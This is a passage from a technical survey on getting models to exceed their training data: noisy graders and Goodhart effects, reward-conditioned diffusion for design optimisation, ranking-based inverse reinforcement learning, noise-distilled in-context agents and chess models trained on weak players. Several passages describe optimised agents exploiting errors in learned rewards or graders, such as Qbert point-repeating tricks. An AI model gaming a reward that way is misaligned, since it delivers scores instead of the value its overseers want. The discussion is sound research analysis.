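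One method starts with targets known to be safe, fits a curve with uncertainty bands to the results, and tries a new target only if the curve predicts that the cost is very likely to stay within the limit. The average cost stayed within the limit in all nine robot tasks tested. The same kind of agent exceeded the limit in two of those tasks when its targets were the best recorded reward and the maximum permitted cost.

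### Luck in noisy grades

A noisy grader creates the same problem as a random environment. Suppose an output has a true value V, and the grader gives it a score of V + E, where E is the grader's error. Let V and E be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since both contribute to the score in the same way, each accounts for half of it on average:

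E[V | score = u] = u/2.

Outputs that scored 4 have an expected true value of 2, and a second, independent grade would also average 2. A model asked for a score of 4 learns to produce such outputs, but it cannot reproduce the lucky grading errors that raised their scores.

With normal errors, a higher score still means a higher expected true value. This can change if very large errors are more common. Suppose 1% of the grader's errors come from a normal distribution that is ten times as wide. The table shows the expected true value at each score.

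| Requested score | All errors normal | 1% of errors from the wider distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Ordinary errors so rarely produce a score of 6 that about 90% of the outputs with this score got it through one of the large errors. The response curve therefore falls even if the model has learned the data perfectly. If the data stopped at 4, a model that continued the earlier trend might do better at 6 than one trained on real outputs that scored 6, though the data would not guarantee this.

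*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies heavy-tailed grading errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. It proves that in many cases, as optimisation for the score becomes extreme, true value falls back to that of an average output. In other cases, true value keeps rising despite the errors. Whether a very high score is worth requesting therefore depends on the grader's largest errors, which are rare and hard to study.

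Labelling outputs with the grader's accuracy avoids part of this problem. Suppose a model learns to predict scores from outputs labelled with σ, the standard deviation of the grader's errors. The average error is zero at every value of σ, because σ doesn't indicate whether an output was graded too high or too low. But among outputs that scored 4 in the normal example, the average error is 2. Asking for a high score therefore favours outputs that were graded too high, while asking for σ = 0 doesn't.

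The two labels can also be combined. In the normal example, outputs that score 4 have an expected value of 4/(1 + σ²), which is 2 when σ is 1, 3.2 when σ is 0.5 and 4 when σ is 0. But a grader with σ = 1 gives scores above 4 to about one output in 430, while only about one in 32,000 is truly worth that much. Requesting a high score and a low σ together therefore requires a much rarer output, as well as a more accurate grader than any in the data.

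Even with an accuracy label, the model has to extrapolate to σ = 0, and it may repeat any mistakes that all the graders share. Using the model's predicted scores to choose the best of many outputs will favour outputs that the model overrates.

Luck can also affect the accuracy label. Suppose 20 graders all have a true error rate of 30%, and someone estimates each grader's rate from 50 answers. The best of the 20 will appear to have an error rate of about 18%, and the model will learn to associate the 18% label with verdicts that are wrong 30% of the time. With 1,000 answers per grader, the best rate would appear to be about 27%.

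## Reward-conditioned diffusion models asked for better designs

Engineers who design proteins, materials or robot bodies often have a fixed set of designs with measured scores, and want a new design that scores higher than all of them. Testing a candidate can be slow and expensive, so they try to find promising ones using only the existing data. Researchers call this offline optimisation.

One approach trains a model to predict a design's score, then searches for the design with the highest prediction. The search often finds a design with a high predicted score that is actually poor or impossible to make. The inverse approach, which *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) calls "backward", trains a generator p(design | score) and conditions it on a high score. Kumar and Levine's model inversion networks are an early example, and *Black-Box Optimization From Small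 Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) still uses them as a baseline.

Many recent generators are diffusion models. During training, researchers add random noise to each design in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a design, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the estimated noise. In a reward-conditioned diffusion model, the network also receives the score, so the target score influences every step.

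### A bound with three parts

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, proved a limit on how far the achieved reward can fall short of the target. They assume that n designs have scores and a much larger number, N, do not. This is common in protein design, where laboratories have tested only a small fraction of the known structures. Their method has four steps:

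1. Fit a regression that predicts the score from the design, using the n scored designs.
2. Predict scores for the N unscored designs, adding a little noise to each prediction.
3. Train a diffusion model on those designs, with the predicted scores as labels.
4. Set the label to the target a and generate new designs.

Because the labels come from a regression on all the scored designs, one lucky measurement has little effect on them.

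The main theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each design consists of D numbers, but all designs in the data lie in a flat subspace with only d dimensions, where they follow a normal distribution. The subspace represents the rules that workable designs obey. The true reward is a linear function of the design inside the subspace, and designs outside it incur a penalty that grows with their distance from it. The 2023 paper gave this penalty the wrong sign. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) states the assumption with the correct sign.

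Under these assumptions,

a − average achieved reward ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃.

- E₁ is the error in the learned reward, averaged over the designs that a perfectly trained diffusion model would generate for the target a.
- E₂ is the difference in average reward between those ideal designs and the model's actual designs, ignoring any part of a design that lies outside the subspace.
- E₃ is the average penalty for leaving the subspace.

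### Leverage inside the guarantee

With high probability, the error in the learned reward satisfies

E₁ ≤ C √Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σₐ) × √(d log n / n).

C is a constant. Σ̂ = (X′X + λI)/n describes the spread of the scored designs, which are the rows of X, and λ is a small number that stabilises the regression. Σₐ is the average of xx′ over the ideal designs for the target a. Since Tr(Mxx′) = x′Mx for any square matrix M,

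Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σₐ) = n × average of x′(X′X + λI)⁻¹x.

Apart from the λ term, the quantity in the average is the leverage that chemists use to check whether a molecule is too far from their training data. The trace is therefore the number of scored designs times the average leverage of the ideal designs, and the bound becomes

E₁ ≤ C √(d log n × average leverage).

The factor of d log n makes the bound hold for every design at once, whereas the standard error of a single prediction doesn't include this factor. This matters because the method selects designs with high predicted reward, whose rewards the regression is especially likely to overestimate.

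Yuan and colleagues ran a simulation with D = 64, d = 16 and 8,192 scored designs. True rewards in the data had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ideal design for the target a has a value of about a in the direction that raises reward and ordinary random values in the other 15 directions, so the average leverage is roughly

(a² + 15) / 8192.

The chemists' warning value, 3d/n, is 48/8192 here. The ideal designs stay below it on average for targets up to about 5.7, even though the best of 8,192 designs would typically have a true reward of only about 3.8. As with the news articles, an extreme value in the one direction that matters is hard to detect among many ordinary features.

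If the reward is linear, such a target adds little error to the reward estimate. At 5.7, the standard error is less than a tenth of the noise in a single measurement. The other two parts of the bound are more worrying.

### The cost of a high target

For the error within the subspace, Yuan and colleagues give a bound of the form

E₂ ≤ a × shift(a) × ((d²D + D²d) / N)^(1/6),

apart from constants and logarithms. The factor shift(a) measures how much worse the diffusion model's errors are at the target than in the data. In a special case, they show that it is at most proportional to the larger of a and d. The error bound therefore grows in proportion to a at first, then as a² once a exceeds d. Their proof supports √d in place of d, which would be 4 instead of 16 in the simulation.

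These formulas show how the error can grow, but they don't provide a usable limit on the target. The diffusion model in the simulation was trained on 65,536 designs, which makes the last factor about 1.04. The bound on E₂ is therefore larger than the target unless the omitted constants are small. Halving the last factor would take 64 times as many designs.

The bound on the average distance from the subspace also grows with the target a, roughly in proportion to √(a² + d) when the other quantities are fixed. If the actual distance grows this way and the penalty is proportional to its square, the penalty eventually grows as a² while the requested reward grows only as a, so beyond some point a higher target lowers the achieved reward.

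In the simulation, which used a squared penalty, achieved reward rose almost in line with the target at first, then levelled off and fell. As the target increased, the generated designs moved further from the subspace, and their rewards became more spread out and fell further below the target.

Li and colleagues use the theory to choose a target that guarantees at least the average reward of the scored designs. If that average is s, the target should exceed it by an amount of the order of

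(d/n) √(log n).

With the simulation's numbers, this is about 0.006, apart from a constant. The guarantee also assumes that the penalty for leaving the subspace is negligible and that there are far more than n³ unscored designs. When n is 8,192, n³ is over 500 billion. The guarantee does not ensure a design better than the best one in the data.

Yuan and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, which a neural network has to estimate. This version replaces leverage with the largest possible ratio between the network's squared error on the ideal designs and its squared error on the data. Like Wei and colleagues' ratio, it has no upper limit unless something restricts the error function. The guarantee also needs much more data. For the least smooth reward function the theorem allows and d = 16, halving the estimation error takes about 262,000 times as many scored designs.

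### Images and robot movements with extreme targets

Yuan and colleagues also tested high targets on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. As the true reward, they used an image classifier with a randomly chosen final layer, which happened to favour colourful, vivid scenes. They trained a second network to predict this reward from small photographs and used its predictions to steer the image generator. At each step, the push on the image was proportional to

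(target − predicted reward) × (direction that raises predicted reward).

The target therefore also controls how hard the program pushes. When the predicted reward is 0.5, the program pushes 31 times as hard with a target of 16 as with a target of 1.

The researchers generated 100 images for each combination of five targets, from 1 to 16, and five steering strengths. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between predicted and true reward, so checking only the predicted reward would have missed much of the problem. In their sample images, the colours became more vivid as the target rose, but the image quality deteriorated.

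Li and colleagues also tested Decision Diffuser, which generates a sequence of movements for a simulated robot to match a target return. When the model was trained on a mixture of medium and expert recordings of the hopper robot, the achieved return fell once the target exceeded 320, even though returns up to 400 were theoretically attainable.

### Asking only for the best observed score

Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, take a more cautious approach. Their method, DDOM, sets the target to the best score in the dataset and relies on classifier-free guidance to go further. The network learns to estimate noise both with the label and without it, and the program combines the two estimates:

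(1 + γ) × estimate with label − γ × estimate without label.

When γ is 0, this is ordinary conditional generation. A larger γ exaggerates the label's effect. The proof by Yuan and colleagues does not cover this technique, but *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides error bounds for models trained this way.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues tested how the scores of DDOM's generated points change with the target score on the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs and three equally high peaks. They removed the best 10% of the points, trained on the rest and generated 256 points for each target. Some generated points scored higher than any training point, but both the average and the best score were highest when the target equalled the best training score.

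The shape of the function made this success easier. The removed points lie around the three peaks, and the remaining points surround most of those areas, so the peaks are still inside the convex hull of the training inputs even though their scores are above the observed range. If a generated point is meant for the edge of a gap, a small error can put it on a higher point inside the gap. The linear reward that Yuan and colleagues assume has no peak inside the data, and a higher reward always means moving further in the same direction.

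### Results on design benchmarks

Design-Bench is a standard collection of offline optimisation problems. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues tested DDOM on six of them, including designing robot bodies, superconducting materials, DNA sequences and drugs. DDOM's average rank of 2.8 was the best among the methods they compared.

*Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* used targets above the observed range and allows a direct comparison with the training data. The table shows the true score of the best of each method's 128 candidates, averaged over several runs. A score of 1 equals that of the best design in the full dataset, including designs left out of training. Gradient ascent changes a design step by step to raise its predicted score. The conservative model does the same, but uses a scoring model trained to predict low scores for unfamiliar designs.

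| Task | Best in training data | Gradient ascent | Conservative model | Reward-conditioned diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 | 0.954 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.972 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 | 0.645 |
| Hopper controller | 0.272 | not tested | not tested | 0.143 |

Diffusion beat the best training design on three of the four tasks. The improvement on the ant is less impressive than it looks, because the model was trained on only the worst 40% of the known designs, and the other 60% already beat the best design it saw. Its best result on the ant was still below 1. The conservative model did almost as well on both robot bodies without any target label. Only an evolutionary search averaged above 1 on the ant (1.214), and its results varied widely between runs.

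On the superconductor task, a random forest trained on the full dataset provided the "true" score, so 0.645 is a prediction about materials that nobody made. The comparison also favours diffusion somewhat, because the researchers tuned the diffusion model using high-scoring designs that were unavailable to the other methods. The table omits model inversion networks because the paper reports identical figures for them and another method, probably by mistake.

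Diffusion failed on the hopper controller, where its best candidate scored about half as much as the best training example. Each controller consists of 5,126 numbers, and the model had only 1,600 controllers to learn from.

These scores are also a poor guide to the quality of a typical output. Taking the best of 128 candidates makes sense for an engineer who can test them all, but someone who uses a single output needs the average to be good.

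### Learning which changes improve a design

Chan and colleagues' method, GENhance, improves texts and proteins without using an absolute target label. An encoder turns each example into a list of numbers and learns to make one of them higher for the better of any two examples. A decoder learns to reconstruct the original from the list. To improve an example, GENhance raises that one number slightly and decodes the changed list.

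Chan and colleagues tested this on film reviews after removing every strongly positive review from the training data and keeping only 200 mildly positive ones. They generated 25,000 reviews and ranked them with the encoder. A separate judge, trained on the full dataset, rated 49.7% of the top 1,000 as strongly positive. An ordinary generator with a separate ranking model reached 26.7%.

Besides raising the number, the full method trained the encoder to rank the decoder's reconstructions correctly. Without that training, the figure fell to 23.6%, below the ordinary generator. Better ranking of machine-written text may therefore explain much of the result. The underlying language model's pretraining may also have helped, since its data probably included plenty of enthusiastic writing, and the positive reviews were removed only afterward. On proteins, GENhance produced sequences with higher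 computed stability than any in the training set.

Several newer methods also learn how to improve designs. *ROOT* (2025) argues that DDOM depends on data that may contain little information about good designs far from those it includes. It learns a random process that transforms low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones. Other methods arrange the data into sequences of rising scores and train a model to continue them. *Learning Design-Score Manifold to Guide Diffusion Models for Offline Optimization* (2025) still conditions on a target score, but trains a diffusion model on designs and scores together so that it can predict either from the other.

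One advantage of learning improvements is that the training data contain many examples of them. A model can learn what turns a design that scores 4 into one that scores 6, then apply the same change to one that scores 8. This still assumes that changes that help mediocre designs also help the best ones. For example, if heavier legs make a robot more stable only up to a point, a model trained only on light robots will keep adding weight past that point.

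### Testing on a held-out top band

An engineer can test a generator by training it only on designs that score below a cutoff, then asking it for designs with the same scores as those held out above the cutoff.

Even with this split, someone has to judge the generated designs, which are new and have no measured scores. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* therefore compared five cheap measures of success on the four tasks in the table:

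- **Predicted reward:** the average score that a separate validation model predicts for the best 128 generated designs.
- **Agreement:** how close the predicted scores are to the requested ones.
- **Fréchet distance:** how much the generated designs differ as a group from the held-out designs, using the validation model's learned features.
- **Density and coverage:** whether the generated designs resemble the held-out ones and represent their full variety.
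- **Denoising loss:** how well the diffusion model removes noise from the held-out designs when given their true scores.

For seven combinations of task and guidance method, the researchers trained many diffusion models with different settings and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the true reward. Agreement had the strongest correlation in three combinations, Fréchet distance in two, predicted reward and denoising loss in one each, and density and coverage in none.

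Predicted reward may do worse than agreement because it favours designs that the validation model overrates, whereas agreement counts a prediction far above the requested score as an error. But seven comparisons are too few for a reliable ranking, and denoising loss did best only on the hopper controller, where the models failed anyway.

Guidance strength had a large effect on true reward. Too little guidance missed the high-scoring designs, while too much produced poor designs that the validation model rated highly. A held-out band can help an engineer choose the guidance strength.

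The validation model trained on the held-out band as well as the training data, an advantage no one will have in practice. Above the best known score there are no held-out designs, so the validation model must extrapolate too, and the measures that rely on such designs can't be used. The test's targets were also certain to be attainable, because the held-out band consists of designs that someone had already found. The next band up may contain no designs at all.

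Extrapolating successfully over one gap in scores therefore does not prove that a model will succeed over the next. Suppose a dataset has scores up to 8, and a model trained on scores up to 6 produces designs that truly score 8. If an engineer retrains it on all the data and asks for 10, reaching that score may require designs outside the subspace of workable ones, or the best possible score may be 9.

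The engineer can learn more by repeating the test with several cutoffs. If the model exceeds a cutoff of 4 by two points, a cutoff of 5 by one and a cutoff of 6 by only half a point, that would suggest it would fall short if asked for 10. A gain of two points at every cutoff would be more encouraging, but the engineer would still have to assume that the gain continues beyond 8.

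## Robots taught by demonstrations with known amounts of noise

Robotics researchers have also used supervisor-quality labels, which are based on how good the demonstrator is instead of how good the result is. They can create these labels by replacing a known share of a demonstrator's actions with random ones and using that share as the label. A learner might then follow the trend from noisy behaviour to clean behaviour, and on to behaviour better than the clean demonstrations.

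The best-known methods use this label to infer a reward function rather than giving it to the agent. They then train a new agent to maximise that reward. Researchers call the inference step inverse reinforcement learning. Earlier versions usually looked for a reward that made the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so the new agent ended up about as good as the demonstrator.

### Learning a reward from a ranking

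Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, looked instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, has three steps:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A network learns to predict a reward for each state by comparing short clips from pairs of demonstrations.
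3. A new agent practises in the environment and learns to maximise the predicted reward.

If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to A and B, the network's probability that the second clip is better is

e^B / (e^A + e^B).

With totals of 3 and 5, this probability is 88%. Training raises the probability of the correct answer. The total is not capped at that of the best demonstration, so the network can assign a higher reward to behaviour that no demonstration contains.

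The ranking can contain mistakes. On the hopper robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the ranked pairs. Crowd workers who ranked recordings of Atari games got between 63% and 88% of the pairs right, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator on five of eight games.

### Making the ranking with noise

D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, does not need anyone to rank the demonstrations:

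1. Train a clone, a policy that imitates the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At a level of ε, it takes a random action with probability ε.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking and train a new agent on it, as in T-REX.

The researchers used 20 noise levels for the robot tasks, with five runs at each. The table compares the agents with the best demonstration they learned from. The two methods used different demonstrations, so their scores are not comparable.

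| Task | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX agent | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |
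| Hopper robot | see below | see below | 1,168 | 2,072 |
| Halfcheetah robot | see below | see below | 188 | 973 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of eight games, and D-REX did so on eight of nine tasks. T-REX's simulated robots, measured by distance travelled, went further than the best demonstration on hopper and halfcheetah, but fell short on the ant when they learned from the better of two sets of demonstrations. When it learned from recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best player on three games but not on Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

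These results somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Each agent's score in the table is the average for the best of three training runs, and picking the best run required the true score, which someone without a reward function would not have. The Qbert scores come from tricks that earn points repeatedly, and T-REX's predicted reward on that game matched the true score poorly. On Pong, D-REX's agent did far worse than the clone, which scored 8.6. On hopper, an older imitation method called GAIL scored 2,700 from the same demonstrations without any ranking. The halfcheetah agent scored five times as much as its demonstrator, but well-trained agents score over 10,000.

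### When the new agent is guaranteed to be better

The D-REX paper also gives a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The new agent's average return is then higher than the demonstrations' average if

V* − V_D > δ + 2e / (1 − γ).

V* is the return of the best possible policy and V_D is the average return of the demonstrations, so the left side is the room for improvement. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. The remaining term, δ, is the largest difference between the new agent and the best possible policy in the discounted total of any feature.

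With γ = 0.99, the last term is 200e, because small errors add up over many steps. If the best policy earns 60 and the demonstrations average 40, the condition requires e to be below 0.1 even when δ is zero. If the demonstrations average 58, e must be below 0.01. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, as long as the demonstrations still reveal the reward accurately.

Nobody can check this condition from the demonstrations alone, because the error e covers every state, including those no demonstration reached, and δ depends on a policy that nobody has. The guarantee also concerns the average demonstration, whereas the table uses the best one.

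Rankings help reduce e by ruling out rewards that would misorder the demonstrations. Under simplifying assumptions, Brown, Goo and Niekum show that each random comparison eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so seven comparisons would eliminate about 99%. Comparisons between noisy copies of one clone are less varied than random ones, so they may eliminate fewer candidates.

### The shape of the noise-performance curve

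D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) shows that this ignores the size of the gaps between them. If the predicted total rewards of the cleanest and noisiest of three runs are held fixed, D-REX's loss is lowest when the middle run's total is exactly halfway between them, whether its noise level is 50% or 1%. A network trained on many runs may not predict exactly that midpoint, but the loss pushes it in that direction.

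The researchers added noise to trained agents on five Atari games and five robot tasks and measured how performance fell. The results followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid,

performance = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀,

where c sets the height, k the steepness, x₀ the position of the steepest point and y₀ the lowest level when performance falls with noise. The average R², the share of variation that a curve explains, was 0.996 for the sigmoid and 0.812 under D-REX's assumption.

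This shape makes it risky to predict clean behaviour from noisy behaviour. In the table, the true curve has c = 100, k = −10, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0. The straight line is fitted only to noise levels of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The other sigmoid has half the height and its steepest point at 0.37.

| Noise level | True performance | Straight line | Other sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
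| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 95.3 | 11.1 | 48.8 |

The line predicts 11 at zero noise, where the true value is 95. A line fitted to the steep part, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, predicts 119, which is too high. Knowing that the curve is a sigmoid doesn't solve the problem either, because the two sigmoids differ by only about 0.2 at the noisy end but by more than 46 at the clean end.

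Self-supervised reward regression avoids this difficulty because it can run its own policy without noise, so the clean end is in its data. It has five steps:

1. Learn a first reward and a policy from the demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour while the policy learns to resemble them.
2. Run the policy at many noise levels and score each run with the first reward.
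3. Fit a sigmoid to these scores.
4. Train a second reward network so that its total for each run equals the sigmoid's value at that run's noise level.
5. Train a new agent on the second reward.

The sigmoid smooths out errors in the first reward. The researchers also add noise to the policy in step 1, so that the first reward is more reliable on noisy runs. The new agents scored about 2.6 to 3.3 times as much as the best demonstration:

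| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | Self-supervised reward regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, the researchers learned five rewards and kept the one that correlated best with the true reward, so these results also depend on information that a user would lack.

They then taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five human-guided demonstrations. In its successful strokes, the robot returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did, and the ball's downward acceleration, a sign of topspin, was 14% higher. But only 75% of its strokes succeeded, whereas all five demonstrations cleared the net.

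Using random noise to make bad examples has weaknesses. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that the effect of the noise depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment. Noise also reproduces only some of the ways a demonstrator can perform badly.

### What these methods extrapolate

None of these methods asks for less noise than the cleanest runs in its data, and zero noise means the clone's own skill, not perfection. Suppose there are many possible actions and the clone picks the best one with probability 0.6. With noise, its error rate is about

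1 − 0.6(1 − ε),

which falls from 100% at ε = 1 to 40% at ε = 0. An error rate of zero would require ε = −0.67. No recording can have that label, and a user who didn't know the clone's skill couldn't calculate it. A conditional policy trained on the same runs and asked for zero noise would simply reproduce the clone.

The improvement comes from extrapolating the reward to new states and then searching for behaviour that earns it. D-REX's agents practised for 1 million steps on the robot tasks and 50 million frames on Atari. They never saw the true score, but they saw where their actions led. A model prompted with a better label has to produce the better behaviour without this practice, so a threefold gain here is poor evidence that prompting would achieve a similar gain.

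Agents that practise can also exploit errors in the reward, as the searches for high-scoring designs did. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that had very low error on test data but still produced poor agents, because optimisation drove the agents into unfamiliar states. A model that is only given a new label does not search for such states, although it may still behave badly.

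Other supervisors' bad examples can reveal what good behaviour looks like only if their mistakes resemble added noise. If a demonstrator always takes an unnecessary detour, the clone will take it too. Adding noise to the clone's actions disrupts the detour, so the runs with the least noise follow it most closely, and D-REX may learn to reward it. T-REX could correct this if some demonstrations avoided the detour and a person ranked them higher. The graders who all misjudge the same answers pose the same problem as this demonstrator.

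### Agents that continue a trend of falling noise

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, used a setup closer to prompting a single model. They recorded a demonstrator over many episodes of the same task, starting with random actions and gradually reducing the noise. A transformer learned to predict the next action from the preceding states, actions and rewards. On a new task, the transformer's memory started empty and filled with its own attempts, while its parameters stayed fixed.

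To test whether the agent could outperform the demonstrations it learned from, the researchers stopped reducing the noise while the demonstrator was still at 40% or 50% of optimal performance. All three tasks involve finding something hidden.

| Task | Best demonstrator in the data | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room: find a goal on a grid | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door: find a key, then a door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
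| Watermaze: find a platform in a 3D arena | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The agent reached almost 90% of optimal performance in Dark Room. It may have learned that behaviour improves over time and continued the trend past the last noise level. But it could also have removed the noise without extrapolating any trend, by choosing the demonstrator's most common action. Dark Room has five actions, so a demonstrator that acts at random half the time still takes its intended action 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The agent also sees the true rewards of its own attempts, over as many as 250 episodes in Dark Room, while a model prompted once does not.

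The data still had to contain enough successes. In Key-to-Door, an agent trained on a demonstrator at 30% of optimal performance still beat it. At 15%, where the demonstrator rarely reached the door, the agent learned to find the key but not the door. Reducing the noise over 2,000 episodes per task worked better than reducing it over 200, 4,000 or 10,000.

In *Vintix*, Polubarov and colleagues (2025) adapted this kind of data to robots by blending each of the demonstrator's movements with a random one. Reducing the noise at a constant rate often made performance jump from random to skilled, as expected from a steep sigmoid, so they tuned the noise schedule for some tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) extends the data to 209 training tasks in ten domains and holds back 46 tasks to test whether an agent can adapt to a new task, rather than whether it can surpass its demonstrator.

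### Estimating how good each demonstrator is

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how much noise a demonstrator has. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate it from the demonstrations and a record of who gave each one. When there is a fixed set of actions, their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator i chooses action a in state s with probability

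ρᵢ(s) × π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of actions).

Here π is the ideal policy and ρᵢ(s), between 0 and 1, is the demonstrator's expertise in that state. ILEED learns both together and returns π, the policy at an expertise of 1. This is very close to conditioning a model on a perfect supervisor, except that the formula fixes how behaviour changes with expertise.

Even with the formula, the ideal policy can be ambiguous. If there are two actions and two demonstrators go left 90% and 70% of the time, the ideal policy might always go left, with expertise levels of 0.8 and 0.4, or it might equally go left 90% of the time, with levels of 1 and 0.5. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the ideal policy can be recovered if the features that determine expertise are known and link different states closely enough. A demonstrator's expertise in one state then limits what it can be in others.

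In one experiment, three demonstrators had to unlock a door, cross a strip of lava and reach a square. Each was skilled at one task and acted optimally only part of the time in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70 against the best demonstrator's 0.44 when they acted optimally 1% of the time in their weaker tasks, and 0.86 against 0.90 when they did so 50% of the time. Its gain in the 1% case came from combining skills already in the data. On human data, ILEED ranked five groups of chess players in the right order.

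Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, define expertise as the share of a demonstrator's actions that come from an optimal policy; the rest come from a partly trained one. Their method, LEOS-IL, alternates between estimating which actions are optimal and estimating each demonstrator's expertise. An expert checks a few actions, because the method could otherwise mislabel good actions as bad and bad ones as good. A new agent is then trained with the estimated optimality as its reward.

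With six demonstrators whose expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates of expertise were off by less than 0.004 on average. The ant agent scored 6,085, close to the optimal policy's 6,766, while ordinary cloning scored 1,342. When expertise ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the ant agent still scored 5,932, but the first estimates were much too high, ranging from 0.18 to 0.29 on the walker robot. Practice and relabelling later corrected most of the wrongly labelled actions. Since the data always included optimal actions, the method mainly had to find them, and none of its agents outscored the optimal policy.

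## Chess and language models that outperform weak supervisors without a quality label

The agent in Dark Room may have beaten its demonstrator just by choosing the demonstrator's most common action, without continuing any trend in the noise. Other models also outperform their supervisors without a quality label. They provide a control for the cases that use one, because a label is only useful if the same model does better with it than without it.

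### Chess models trained on weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on games from the chess website Lichess, leaving out stronger players by capping the rating. They trained a separate 50-million-parameter model for each of three caps: 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and were not given the board or the rules.

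The models' input contained only the moves and the result, not the players' ratings. In the researchers' example, the result comes after the last move. A user therefore couldn't request a stronger player or a win.

The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three difficulty levels. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Sampling at a temperature of τ raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable option.

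At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. At a temperature of 1, none of the models exceeded their caps.

In games played by the model with the lowest cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder, so avoiding a few blunders could account for much of the higher rating.

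### Why the most common move can beat every player

Suppose three players often reach the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a blunder, always the same one, that the other two never play. In their combined games, the best move occurs 40% of the time and each blunder 20%. A model that always plays the most common move gets this position right every time, although each player usually gets it wrong.

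If all three have the same favourite blunder, it occurs 60% of the time, and the same model always blunders. The table shows how often a perfectly trained model would play the best move in each case.

| Temperature | Each player has a different blunder | All players share a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature therefore removes independent errors but makes shared errors more frequent.

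At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the average of the players' probabilities. If k players supply moves equally often in every position and earn average rewards R₁ to Rₖ, the model earns

(R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k,

which can't be more than the best player earns. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low enough temperature beats the best player exactly when always choosing the most probable move does.

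The players can also have different strengths. Suppose each of ten players is perfect in a different kind of position and picks randomly among 30 legal moves in the others. In any position, the best move occurs 13% of the time and every other move 3%, so the most common move is always the best one.

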